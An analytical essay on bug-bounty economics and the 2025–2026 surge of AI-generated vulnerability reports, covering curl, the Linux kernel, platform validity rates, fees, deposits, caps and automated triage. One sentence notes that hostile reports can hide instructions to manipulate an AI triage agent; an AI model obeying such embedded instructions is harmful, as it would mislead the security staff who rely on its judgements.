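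The number of active hunters rose by 72% from 2019 to 2020, and submissions rose by 151%, from 21,157 to 53,098. Valid reports rose from 9,525 to 25,864, but the number of distinct flaws reported rose by only 23%, from 3,444 to 4,232, slightly more than the 21% increase of the year before. Most of the additional valid reports were duplicates, so the share of valid reports that earned a reward fell from 36% to 16%, and the average reward per valid report fell by 66% to $122.

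The limit is clearest in public programs, where valid reports more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, while distinct flaws rose from 1,109 to 1,145. That is one additional flaw for every 334 additional valid reports. Most of the newcomers could not join private programs, so they crowded into the same public ones.

Hunters on Bugcrowd put in much more effort when their circumstances changed, but the extra effort mostly turned up flaws that others had also found. Higher rewards could have the same result if they attracted the same kind of newcomer to the same programs. The measured elasticities could therefore be low even if hunters care a great deal about money.

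Zrahia and colleagues are more hopeful. They calculate that hunters would have found more than twice as many distinct flaws in 2020 if companies had opened enough new programs to keep the rewarded share at its usual 36% or 37%. This assumes that new hunters would have done as well on fresh targets, which is plausible for easy flaws but uncertain for hard ones.

The job-loss explanation has some support. Hunters who joined in the spring of 2020 made 89% fewer submissions a year later, compared with falls of 43% to 62% for earlier groups in their second year. But the study infers the job losses from the timing, and hunters in India and Turkey account for more than 90% of the increase in submissions, so something more local may have contributed. Not all the newcomers were replacing income directly, either. The data include unpaid disclosure programs, where hunters earn points that help them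 get invitations to private programs. The chance that a valid report would earn its reward fell by 70% in the unpaid programs and by 30% in the paid ones.

### How far the two main studies agree

Sridhar and Ng estimate an overall elasticity of about 0.2, as do Wang and colleagues, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Sridhar and Ng count valid reports across programs with a median bounty of $367, while Wang and colleagues count distinct vulnerabilities at a single company that pays thousands of dollars for many of them. Both also measure the reward by what vendors actually paid, so a changing mix of flaws can distort both estimates in the same direction. Correcting for that might double the figure, but at 0.4 a vendor would still have to raise its rewards by 25% to get 10% more flaws reported.

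The studies differ more in how they describe hunters. Sridhar and Ng describe people who are mostly motivated by things other than money, while Wang and colleagues describe a professional minority who respond strongly to it. Both descriptions can be right if that minority is small. HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new hunters responded least to higher rewards and that the best hunters responded more, which is close to what Google's data later showed. Sridhar and Ng couldn't test this because they had no data on bug severity.

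The evidence that higher rewards bring better reports therefore comes almost entirely from one reward increase at Google and a few dozen flaws. It gives a vendor that already attracts skilled hunters a reason to put extra money into its highest rewards instead of spreading it evenly. The evidence is less useful to a small company offering $367, because the professionals who responded to Google's $101,010 might not notice if the company doubled its bounty.

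## How many reports are valid, and what does sorting them cost?

Wang and colleagues could see only the reports that passed Google's sorting. Staff also have to read the rejected reports, which are the majority at many programs. Sophos, a security company with a public program on Bugcrowd, has received 7,091 submissions since December 2017 and paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities (19%), according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. This is a strict measure of validity because it leaves out correct reports that earned nothing, such as duplicates.

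The table compares this with other programs. The Bugcrowd shares come from the counts Zrahia and colleagues published for March to May of each year.

| Program | Period | Share of submissions | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, whole platform | Spring 2019 | 45% | Valid reports, including duplicates |
| | | 16% | Distinct flaws |
| Bugcrowd, whole platform | Spring 2020 | 49% | Valid reports, including duplicates |
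| | | 8% | Distinct flaws |
| GitLab | 2023 | 25% | Reports GitLab judged valid |
| Sophos | Since December 2017 | 19% | Vulnerabilities Sophos paid for |
| HackerOne, whole platform | Early 2026 | About 25% | Findings "confirmed exploitable" |

Low shares of valid reports predate AI writing tools. In the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, Bugcrowd's share of valid reports rose slightly, while the share that identified distinct flaws halved. A platform could therefore truthfully have announced either an improvement or a sharp decline, depending on which measure it used.

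HackerOne's figure should be treated with the same care. In an April announcement, HackerOne (2026) said that the 25% had held steady while submissions grew 76% in a year. That is hard to reconcile with its yearly totals. The 84,900 valid reports in HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) were 7% more than the year before, and HackerOne counted only 8.6% more in the year to June 2026. If submissions stayed level until January 2026 and then ran 76% higher from February to June, the year's submissions would have risen by 32%, nearly four times as fast as valid reports. The valid share may have fallen, many of the spring's reports may not have been assessed by June, or "valid" and "confirmed exploitable" may mean different things. Sprague's figure for the growth in valid reports fits a steady share better, though she may have been comparing single months. The April announcement also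 advertised a new service for sorting reports.

### The growth in volume

HackerOne received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and 22% more than in the second quarter, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). Reports to two platforms that serve cryptocurrency companies grew about as fast. Submissions to Immunefi rose 136% year on year in the first nine months of 2026, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026). HackenProof received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times its total for December 2025. That increase took less than a year, but December may have been a quiet month, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

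Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage, calls January 2026 the end of a "human-only submission era" and dates the AI-driven surge to February, when more capable models came out. February does seem to have been a turning point, but 67% of hunters in HackerOne's own 2025 survey already used AI or automation tools. Intigriti's *Common AI misconceptions debugged* dates a jump in first-time submitters to September 2025. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) describes growth that began in October 2025 and had reached 453% by the spring. Over Wordfence's tracking period, the share of its reports with disclosed AI use rose from 16% to about 66%.

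Reports made with AI can be valid. HackerOne reviewed five months of submissions from "hackbots", programs that hunt for flaws with little human help, and found that 49% were valid, though these tools were best at finding simple, surface-level flaws. But at Bugcrowd, submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most proved false, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*.

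### curl, from 2019 to 2026

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its security team has seven members, and in 2025 only Stenberg worked on curl full time.

The curl project opened a bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. Stenberg told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026) that the team confirmed more than 15% of reports as vulnerabilities from then to 2024. By July 2025 the program had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, about $1,100 each.

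In 2025, reports to curl doubled from the year before, and the confirmed share fell below 5%. In May, Stenberg announced that the team would immediately ban anyone who submitted "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated text). In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, Stenberg said curl had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. He wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the year's submissions by July were slop.

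On these rough figures, hunters reported fewer real flaws in 2025 than in 2024. Reports doubled, which would have cut the confirmed share from 15% to 7.5% if the number of real flaws had stayed the same, but the share fell to 5%. Stenberg suggested that hunters might have used up the easy flaws in the first five years. Recognisable slop can't explain most of the fall, since deleting all of it would have raised the confirmed share only from 5% to about 6%.

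In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* (2026) that some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability. On 26 January he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program would close, and the rewards stopped on the 31st. In new documentation quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), the curl project blames bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

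Part of Stenberg's evidence of abuse was that some reporters passed his questions to a chatbot and pasted back the answers without understanding either. Lower reputation scores deterred few of them, because a newcomer could open another account. Yet he also thought many of these people believed they were helping and had trusted the marketing of AI tools. Misguided reporters took up as much of the team's time as dishonest ones, but a reward mainly tempts people who want the money.

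In February, curl moved its reporting to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

By April, slop was no longer a problem for curl. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports and receiving about twice as many as in 2025, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through a release cycle, it had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026).

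The team closed its intake for all of July. One report still reached Stenberg's private email, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he described immediate relief and time for work that the reports had displaced. He knew of no harm to users, but said it was too early to be sure.

**August to November.** The reports resumed after the break. On 15 September an Anthropic employee, Luna Tong, reported curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. A malicious server could have used it to run code on a computer that was uploading a file, although curl's team thought a successful attack unlikely. On 14 October curl published fixes for it and 21 less severe vulnerabilities. From 26 October it asked hunters to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly.

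Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's AI service for auditing important open-source software. On 5 November the service sent curl 45 more claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities (11%), 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The change recommended in that one would have created the flaw it described. An earlier scan with Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found a single low-severity flaw.

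The 45 claims help test whether bad faith explains low validity rates. curl had asked for the audit, Anthropic had no bounty to collect, and 41 of the claims pointed to something worth fixing. Yet the confirmed share was lower than for ordinary reports in 2026. A competent, honest reporter can therefore have a low validity rate because of a disagreement about which bugs count as vulnerabilities.

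### Did the recovery come from ending the rewards?

curl stopped paying at the end of January, and more capable AI models arrived in February, so the timing fits either explanation. The counts separate them better. For every 100 reports in 2025, the team confirmed fewer than five. At double the volume and a 15% rate, the same length of time in 2026 brought 200 reports and 30 confirmed vulnerabilities. Ending the rewards could have driven away careless reporters, but it gave nobody a new reason to look for real flaws. It can't explain a sixfold rise in them, whereas better tools can.

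The Linux kernel's security list, which has never paid for reports, supports this. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer posting as wtarreau (2026) in *Significant raise of reports*, wrote that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, with slop accounting for the increase, and then to five to ten a day from the start of 2026, most of them correct. The Register's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore* (2026) reports that another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, dated the change in quality to about March. The list went through the same stages as curl, even though it had no reward to remove. It also attracted slop without paying for reports, so money can't be the only reason people send it.

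Evidence from programs that kept paying is mixed. Stenberg asked on social media whether other open-source projects had seen the same shift to more and better reports, and people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, which pays. He called the poll unscientific. The strongest evidence for the reward explanation is that Bugcrowd received a flood of mostly false reports in March, the same month curl's slop faded. Reporters looking for easy money may have moved to programs that still paid. But access to code could also explain the difference, because many of Bugcrowd's customers keep their code private, while an AI tool can read and test all of curl's code before anyone sends a report. Elastic, a search software company that still pays, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents* (2026).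 Neither Elastic nor Wordfence has published a before-and-after validity rate to compare with curl's.

The lull in February may have come from ending the rewards or from changing platforms, since curl did both at once. Stenberg himself wondered whether the move was responsible. The reports returned when curl went back to HackerOne, even though it still paid no rewards. Better tools therefore probably explain most of the rise in real findings. Ending the rewards may well have helped to get rid of the slop, but it's unclear how much. A project that had dropped its rewards in mid-2025 and stayed on the same platform would have been a much better test.

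### The price of a valid finding

Dividing the hours spent on each report by the validity rate gives the staff time behind each valid finding. At an assumed three hours a report, validity rates of 5% and 15% give:

3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 hours

3 ÷ 0.15 = 20 hours

Three hours per report is a cautious assumption for curl. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Each valid finding could therefore have taken 30 to 240 person-hours if 5% of reports were valid, and 10 to 80 if 15% were.

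If an hour of an engineer's time is worth $100, 60 hours of sorting cost $6,000, more than five times curl's average reward. Even if 15% of reports are valid, sorting costs $2,000 per valid finding. In a program with modest rewards, sorting can easily cost more than the bounties, and cutting the bounties saves little unless the number of bad reports also falls.

This calculation assumes that all reports take the same time to review, but a team can reject obvious nonsense in minutes and may spend hours on a detailed report before finding the mistake. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports used to be easy to spot, while the newer ones looked plausible at first. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on a vivid report that turned out to be entirely fabricated. Better-written invalid reports can therefore increase the time spent per valid finding even if the validity rate stays the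 same.

AI tools can also cut the cost of sorting. Elastic built an agent that triages a report for $2 and matches human decisions 85% of the time. If 5% of reports are valid, that is $40 per valid finding. But the agent would disagree with a human on about 209 of 1,390 reports, and the saving is worth much less if those include serious flaws. HackerOne's agents handle close to half of its reports, mostly clear-cut cases. Its total volume is 2.3 times the previous year's, so the other half is still about 15% more than everything it received a year earlier. HackenProof says AI triages 70% of its submissions without human help.

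### When the reports are right

When 15% of reports were valid, curl spent a third as much time sorting reports for each confirmed vulnerability as it had before, but its maintainers were under more strain than ever because the total workload also depends on the number of reports. The table compares a week in mid-2025 with one in May 2026, using April's 15% rate for the second. It assumes that each report takes three hours to sort and each confirmed vulnerability takes another ten to deal with.

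| | Mid-2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | 2 | 7 |
| Sorting | 6 hours | 21 hours |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities a week | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Further work on them | 1 hour | 10.5 hours |
| Total | 7 hours | 31.5 hours |

The time per confirmed vulnerability falls from 70 hours to 30, while the weekly load rises four and a half times. Stenberg's six colleagues might each have had three hours a week for curl, or 18 hours in total. The true load was probably heavier than the table shows, because about 43% of the 2026 reports described ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

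A valid report takes more work than a false one, which is finished once someone rejects it. For a real vulnerability, Stenberg has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and explain it to users in a public advisory. He can't put this off for long, since attackers can find the same flaw with the same tools. The Linux kernel's security team had to bring in more maintainers even though most of its reports were correct, and several people now often report the same bug. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*.

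curl has also started to raise its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. It now classes more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs, such as odd combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. This spares the team an advisory for each one, but it also lowers the confirmed share. Later validity rates for curl will therefore look worse than April's even if the reports are just as good.

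## Which rules keep out bad reports without losing good ones?

A report takes up the vendor's staff time whether or not it is any good, but the hunter who sends it pays none of that cost. A hunter who cares only about money files a report when:

*p* × *R* > *c* + *f*

Here *p* is the chance that the vendor pays, *R* is the reward, *c* is the cost of writing the report, and *f* is any fee for filing it.

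Suppose a hunter has a hunch with a 5% chance of earning $500, worth $25 on average. If writing it up takes two hours of time the hunter values at $20 an hour, filing loses $15 on average, so the hunter drops the idea. If an AI tool drafts the report for $1, filing gains $24. On average, a hundred such reports earn $2,500 for $100 of drafting, and the vendor gets five reports worth paying for and 95 others. If each of those 95 takes three hours of staff time at $100 an hour, they cost the vendor $28,500.

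Cohen, a programmer whose company has to read such reports, describes the same change in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. He guesses that many of the senders are people with home-made tools that are sometimes right, rather than frauds. A report with a 1% chance of success used to be rare because working out the possible attack and answering the vendor's questions both took effort, and now neither does.

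A fee above $24 would stop the 5% hunch, but careful hunters would have to pay it too. Take one who is 90% sure that a flaw is real. If duplicates are as common as they were on Bugcrowd in the spring of 2019, when 36% of valid reports earned a reward, the chance of payment is:

90% × 36% ≈ 32%

The report is then worth about $162 to the hunter. If testing the flaw and writing it up cost $100, the hunter expects to gain $62. A $25 fee takes 40% of that gain. Because only about one report in three earns a reward, hunters pay an average of $77 in fees for each reward. A fee above $62 drives this hunter away too, and the program loses a report of a flaw that is probably real.

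The vendor can separate the two hunters better by returning the deposit for every valid report, including duplicates. The careful hunter then loses the deposit only 10% of the time. On the same assumptions, a $28 deposit would deter the other hunter from reporting the 5% hunch and cost the careful hunter $2.80 on average.

### Fees and deposits in practice

Cohen proposes a deposit of about $100, with a generous refund for anyone who made an honest mistake. He admits that people would argue over who was honest, and that swindlers could open fake programs to collect the deposits. The cryptocurrency platform Cantina already takes deposits, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). It keeps the money for spam and low-effort AI reports and refunds it for good-faith reports that it rejects. In 2025, Stenberg wrote that the curl project would charge people for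 sending slop if it could (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

Jump Crypto ran a month-long security contest in April and May 2026 for Firedancer, its software for checking transactions on the Solana blockchain. According to BTC-ECHO's *Solana von KI-Meldungen überrollt*, 162 hunters sent 809 reports, which contained 127 distinct findings, and at one point 299 reports were waiting for review. Almost half of the valid reports were duplicates, which implies that roughly 250 of the 809 were valid. The contest's rules encouraged duplicates because, according to Immunefi's *Audit Comp* page, repeat reports of an unfixed bug also earned a reward, so a hunter lost little by reporting something that others had probably found.

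In October Jump Crypto began to require hunters to "burn", or permanently destroy, one SOL (Solana's currency, then worth about $100) for each report they want considered for a bounty. Since nobody receives the money, Jump Crypto can't profit from rejecting reports, which removes Cohen's worry about swindlers. But Ng reports that the rule applies even to duplicates, so a hunter whose report is valid but not the first loses about $100.

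Jump Crypto doubled its rewards until 20 November, to between $2,000 and $200,000. Ignoring the cost of writing, a $100 fee makes a report unprofitable if its chance of success is below:

$100 ÷ $2,000 = 5%

$100 ÷ $200,000 = 0.05%

The fee therefore discourages wild guesses about minor flaws. But a 1% chance at the top reward is still worth $2,000, so hunters willing to gamble have a reason to call every flaw critical. Jump Crypto has published no comparison of reports before and after the change, and one would be hard to interpret because the fee and the higher rewards took effect together.

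The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, makes bug hunters burn a small, nonrefundable sum for each report. It discards reports that lack a reproducible demonstration.

### Why hunters don't check their own reports

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags modeled the problem mathematically in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), long before AI-written reports. Hunters in the model divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether those flaws are real. They report every flaw they have confirmed and every possible flaw they haven't checked.

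A hunter's income is the bounty multiplied by the number of valid reports. Checking reports before submitting them doesn't raise that number, because it only removes false ones. Without a rule against invalid reports, false ones don't reduce the hunter's income, so the hunter's best choice is to spend no time checking.

Laszka and colleagues illustrate this with a vendor for which a valid report is worth 10 units and processing any report costs 1. One possible flaw in five is real, and the vendor's best bounty is 2.07. Each valid report arrives with four invalid ones, so the vendor keeps:

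10 − 2.07 − 1 − 4 = 2.93

The table compares three rules by the largest gain each produces in the vendor's net benefit. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose reports are valid often enough. A rate limit caps how many reports each hunter may send. The "validation reward", as modeled, is a charge that the vendor deducts for each invalid report.

| Rule | Every hunter checks well | Some hunters check poorly |
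|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The charge works best for a mixed group of hunters because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A single accuracy threshold for everyone makes slow checkers spend too long on checking or give up. The rate limit is the easiest rule to get wrong, and a vendor that sets it too low can end up worse off than with no rule. None of the rules helps if the bounty is very low, because hunters have little reason to take part.

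Laszka and colleagues calculated these percentages from numbers they chose, not from a real program, though they report similar patterns with other values. The model also assumes that checking always gives the right answer and that all reports cost the same to process. The first assumption is doubtful where hunter and vendor disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, as Anthropic and curl did over most of the scanner's 45 claims. A charge for invalid reports would then punish hunters for disagreeing with the vendor.

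### Reputation and identity

HackerOne introduced an accuracy threshold and a rate limit in 2015 and 2016. Laszka and colleagues cite HackerOne's claim that the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to around 25%. If the number of valid reports stayed the same, the number of invalid ones fell by about 72%. The figures don't show whether the number of valid reports did stay the same, or how much effect each rule had.

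Newer programs use similar restrictions. Since 2023, Sherlock, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, has withheld payment from hunters who have too few valid reports or whose reports are too often invalid. Immunefi limits new accounts to one report a day until the hunter earns a first payment. In February 2026, Node.js, an open-source project with a program on HackerOne, went further and blocked hunters with no track record from submitting reports.

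A ban on newcomers excludes people who may be very good. At Google, a small group of productive newcomers supplied part of the gain after the company raised its bounties in 2024. But Intigriti finds that newcomers now send more reports in their first 30 days than newcomers did a year earlier, so a vendor under pressure has an obvious reason to restrict them. Immunefi's daily limit is a better compromise than a ban, because a newcomer with one good finding can still report it. Invitation-only programs have the same problem as the Node.js rule unless hunters can earn an invitation somewhere else.

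A bad record also does little to deter someone who can open another account, as some of curl's reporters could. HackerOne now requires hunters to verify their identity before they submit to a bounty program, though its unpaid disclosure programs remain open to everyone. Oyama and colleagues point out that identity checks shut out hunters in some countries. Lee says the ratio of good reports to bad is improving, but gives no figures. HackerOne phased in the checks between July and September, when the number of reports reached a record, and it was adding automated closure at the same time, so we can't tell from the published totals what the checks achieved.

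### Proof that the flaw exists

Requiring hunters to demonstrate a flaw makes them do some of the checking that the hunters in Laszka's model skip. Mozilla now requires a reproducible test case for a Firefox bounty, and GitHub began requiring a working demonstration in May 2026.

In March 2026, Google started asking for stronger proof in some tiers of its open-source program. One example is a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service. Google asked only for better evidence in the statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), although the article presented the change as a ban on AI-generated reports.

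On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). Google kept processing reports it already had and accepting new ones about its software supply chain, the systems it uses to build and distribute the software. It directed other hunters to its remaining programs and promised an update in early 2027.

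The proof rule evidently did not reduce bad reports enough for Google to keep the program open. It covered only certain tiers, and there may have been more bad reports without it. But a proof requirement mostly gives staff a reason to reject a report, and a person or a program still has to read it first. AI tools can also produce demonstrations that look convincing. A commenter on Cohen's post had seen chatbots supply simulations that were hard to follow and therefore hard to disprove.

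Proving that a bug can be exploited takes good hunters time, and some can't do it lawfully. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported leaked private keys, the secret codes that give access to a system. The people reviewing its reports demanded evidence that the keys could be exploited, which GitGuardian could have gotten only by attacking the system. They closed the reports as informative, without a bounty. The Ethereum Foundation avoids this problem by asking hunters to attack a test network on their own computers. But it doesn't accept a test of one piece of code in isolation, because other parts of the network might block the attack.

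### Apple's cap and the Bynario case

In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports each hunter may have open at once, though it hasn't disclosed the limit. A hunter who reaches it must wait 30 days before filing again but can ask for more capacity, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple also requires a working exploit or other reliable proof. If a hunter repeatedly submits AI findings without checking them, Apple can pause the hunter's open reports for 180 days, and it may remove the hunter after more than two pauses.

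Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, soon reached the limit. According to Sims in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, it had reported eight exploits to Apple the year before. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 possible flaws in three weeks, and Apple's system initially blocked it from reporting five of them.

One of the five was a serious flaw in Screen Sharing, the macOS feature for controlling a Mac from another computer. It affected Macs that still allowed an old form of password login. Somebody who had logged in that way could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. Bynario's chief executive, Alfredo Pesoli, estimated its black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, but no sale took place to test that estimate. Apple contacted Bynario after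 the block and later fixed the flaw, crediting Pesoli and two others.

So Apple got the report, but later than it could have. But Bynario's complaint reached the *Financial Times*, and a less visible hunter might have waited the 30 days or sold the flaw. The case also shows why Apple wanted a limit. In three weeks, seven people with a chatbot had produced six times as many possible flaws as they had reported in the whole previous year. Nobody has published how many of the 50 were real.

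The effect of a cap on open reports also depends on how fast Apple closes them. If the cap were ten and Apple took 90 days to close each report, a hunter could file about 40 a year, however good the reports were. If Apple took 180 days, the hunter could file only half as many. A cap that rose with each confirmed flaw would still limit careless senders, and would have given Bynario some credit for its eight earlier reports. Apple's higher quotas may work this way, but Apple hasn't published the criteria.

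### Letting software do the sorting

HackerOne's AI agents close reports that they classify as clear spam, duplicates, informative or not applicable. Lee writes that HackerOne extended this gradually, and only after the agents proved more accurate than its existing baseline. If the hunter comments on a closed report, a person reviews it, and the vendor can also reopen it. This protects hunters who contest a closure better than those who accept it. HackenProof wants to raise the share of reports that its AI triages alone from 70% to 85% by the end of 2026. Neither platform has said how many valid reports its software wrongly closes.

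Elastic tested its triage agent on 764 reports whose outcomes it knew, and the agent agreed with staff on 85% of them. That figure may overstate how well the agent works, because in a program where a quarter of reports are valid, software that rejected everything would agree with staff 75% of the time. In a sample of 300 reports, staff had accepted 52% of those the agent accepted, and five rounds of corrections raised that share to 68%. When Elastic ran the agent on its full archive, it found that the agent had been too strict about cross-site scripting reports and had rejected valid ones.

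Elastic caught that error because its staff had already judged the same reports. Nobody does that today when software closes a report, but a vendor could have people check a random sample of the closures. Elastic leaves every final decision to a person, partly because a hostile report can contain hidden instructions to manipulate the agent. That protects good hunters but limits how much staff time the agent can save.

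### Whom each rule keeps out

The table shows the rules' likely effects on four kinds of hunter. Most entries are inferred from how the rules work, because few programs have measured which hunters left.

| Rule | Careless filers | Newcomers | Poor hunters | Prolific experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burned fee | Deterred when rewards are small | Pay while still learning what is valid | Hit hardest | Pay for every duplicate |
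| Refundable deposit | Deterred if vendors keep it for bad reports | Must trust the vendor's judgement | Must still find the cash | Have money tied up in many reports |
| Reputation gate | Excluded once they have a bad record | May be excluded entirely | Little effect | Little effect |
| Proof requirement | Deterred unless they can fake it | Need more skill to start | Need time and equipment | More work per report |
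| Cap on open reports | Limited, but not excluded | Little effect | Little effect | Hit hardest |
| Identity check | Can't easily start again | Must verify first | May lack accepted documents | Excluded if they need anonymity |
| Automated closure | Lose their clearest failures | Have no record in their favour | Little effect | Risk losing unusual findings |

For a program with modest rewards, a deposit that the vendor returns for valid duplicates and honest mistakes looks best in theory, provided that hunters trust the vendor to return it. Hunters who can't afford the deposit need another way to report, such as a free submission with no claim to a reward. Firedancer's rule seems to allow this, since its fee applies only to reports that hunters want considered for a bounty. Some organisations have given up on screening. ZCG, which funds work on the cryptocurrency Zcash, closed its bounty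 program but still accepts reports, saying it could not keep rewarding a "disclosure lottery".

Oyama and colleagues model a race between hunters and attackers to find the same severe flaws. Rules that make reporting harder burden only the hunters, because attackers don't file reports. In their main example, making it harder to take part cuts the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Each remaining hunter wins the race more often, so the platform's success rate rises even though attackers reach more flaws first. A vendor can misread that higher rate as a sign that the rule has improved security. The vendor still gains overall if its triage burden is heavy enough, but that threshold rises with the cost of a breach.

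The model leaves out low-quality reports, so it can't measure the benefit vendors most want from the rules, which is fewer of those reports. Laszka's model includes them but leaves out attackers. We therefore can't use either model to compare the bad reports a rule removes with the breaches it allows.

Oyama and colleagues do offer a test that a vendor could apply to its own records. A rule has certainly paid for itself if:

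savings on triage and bounties > cost of a breach × drop in valid severe reports

If a rule saves $200,000 a year and the vendor receives four fewer severe reports, the rule passes the test only if a breach costs less than $50,000. A rule that fails the test may still help, because attackers won't find every unreported flaw. The vendor must also estimate how many severe reports it would have received without the rule, which is hard when AI tools are changing that number from month to month.

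## How often do hunters find the same flaw, and who should be paid?

A hunter can find a real flaw, prove it and describe it well, and still earn nothing because somebody else reported it first. The share of reports this happens to is often given as 30 to 40%. Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) give that figure without a citation in *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*. The most likely source is a 2016 workshop paper by Zhao, Laszka, Maillart and Grossklags, which they cite in the next sentence but not for this number. If the figure does come from that paper, it describes programs from a decade ago.

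In the Bugcrowd counts that Zrahia and colleagues published, duplicates make up a similar share of all submissions but a far larger proportion of valid reports. The table sets these counts beside those from Jump Crypto's Firedancer contest.

| Program | Period | Duplicates as a share of all submissions | Duplicates as a share of valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, whole platform | Spring 2019 | 29% | 64% |
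| Bugcrowd, whole platform | Spring 2020 | 41% | 84% |
| Firedancer contest | Spring 2026 | About 15% | Almost half |

A third measure gives much lower numbers. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, cites a study of Chrome in which 15 of 668 flaws (2.25%) had more than one independent finder. Counting flaws rather than reports can give a lower figure. If hunters report nine flaws once each and a tenth flaw eleven times, half of the 20 reports are duplicates, but only 10% of the flaws have a second finder. Chrome's flaws are also harder to find than most website flaws.

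AI tools have made duplicate reports common in projects that rarely saw them. Willy Tarreau, the Linux kernel maintainer, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that two people finding the same bug "never happened before" and now happened daily. According to the kernel's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, bugs found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day". In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a maintainer who sorts 20 to 40 reports a week says he usually sees three to five duplicates. If that is a weekly total, duplicates make up about 8% to 25% of reports, but he may mean three to five reports of the same flaw.

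### What the first-reporter rule does to pay

Most programs pay only the first hunter to report a flaw. The vendor needs to hear about it only once, and if it paid everyone in full, a hunter could collect again through a friend or a second account. Google's *Duplicates* says that hunters have lost weeks of work to a report filed minutes earlier, or in one case seconds, and that this happens with complex chains of flaws as well as obvious ones. Some vendors make exceptions. Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* recommends paying for a report if it causes the vendor to make a change, a principle known as "touch the code, pay the bug".

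The chance that a report earns money is therefore the product of two others:

chance of payment = chance of being valid × chance of being first if valid

On Bugcrowd this came to 45% × 36% ≈ 16% in spring 2019, and 49% × 16% ≈ 8% a year later.

Suppose a hunter spends 20 hours on each report, 80% of the reports are valid, and the reward is $1,000. A hunter with no competitors expects to earn:

80% × $1,000 ÷ 20 = $40 an hour

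Now let each hunter in the program have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, and let everyone who finds it be equally likely to file first. With *n* hunters, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Each hunter has an equal share of that, so dividing by *n*, and then by the 10% chance of finding the flaw, gives the chance of being first for a hunter who has found it:

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (0.1 × *n*)

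| Hunters | Chance that someone reports the flaw | Chance that a finder is first | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | $40 |
| 5 | 41% | 82% | $33 |
| 20 | 88% | 44% | $18 |
| 50 | 99% | 20% | $8 |

Going from 20 hunters to 50 makes the vendor a little more likely to hear about the flaw and cuts each hunter's average pay by more than half. With 50 hunters, five find it on average. They spend 100 hours between them, and four of them get nothing.

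The vendor pays one reward either way, so duplicated work does it little harm beyond the extra reports it has to sort. That may be why *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a mathematical model of bounty programs, finds that policies to reduce duplicates can leave the vendor worse off. In some cases in the model, the vendor should also lower its reward as more hunters join. Hunters are likely to disagree. For each of 20 hunters to earn the $40 an hour that one would earn alone, the vendor in the example would have to raise the reward to about $2,280, which might attract still more competitors.

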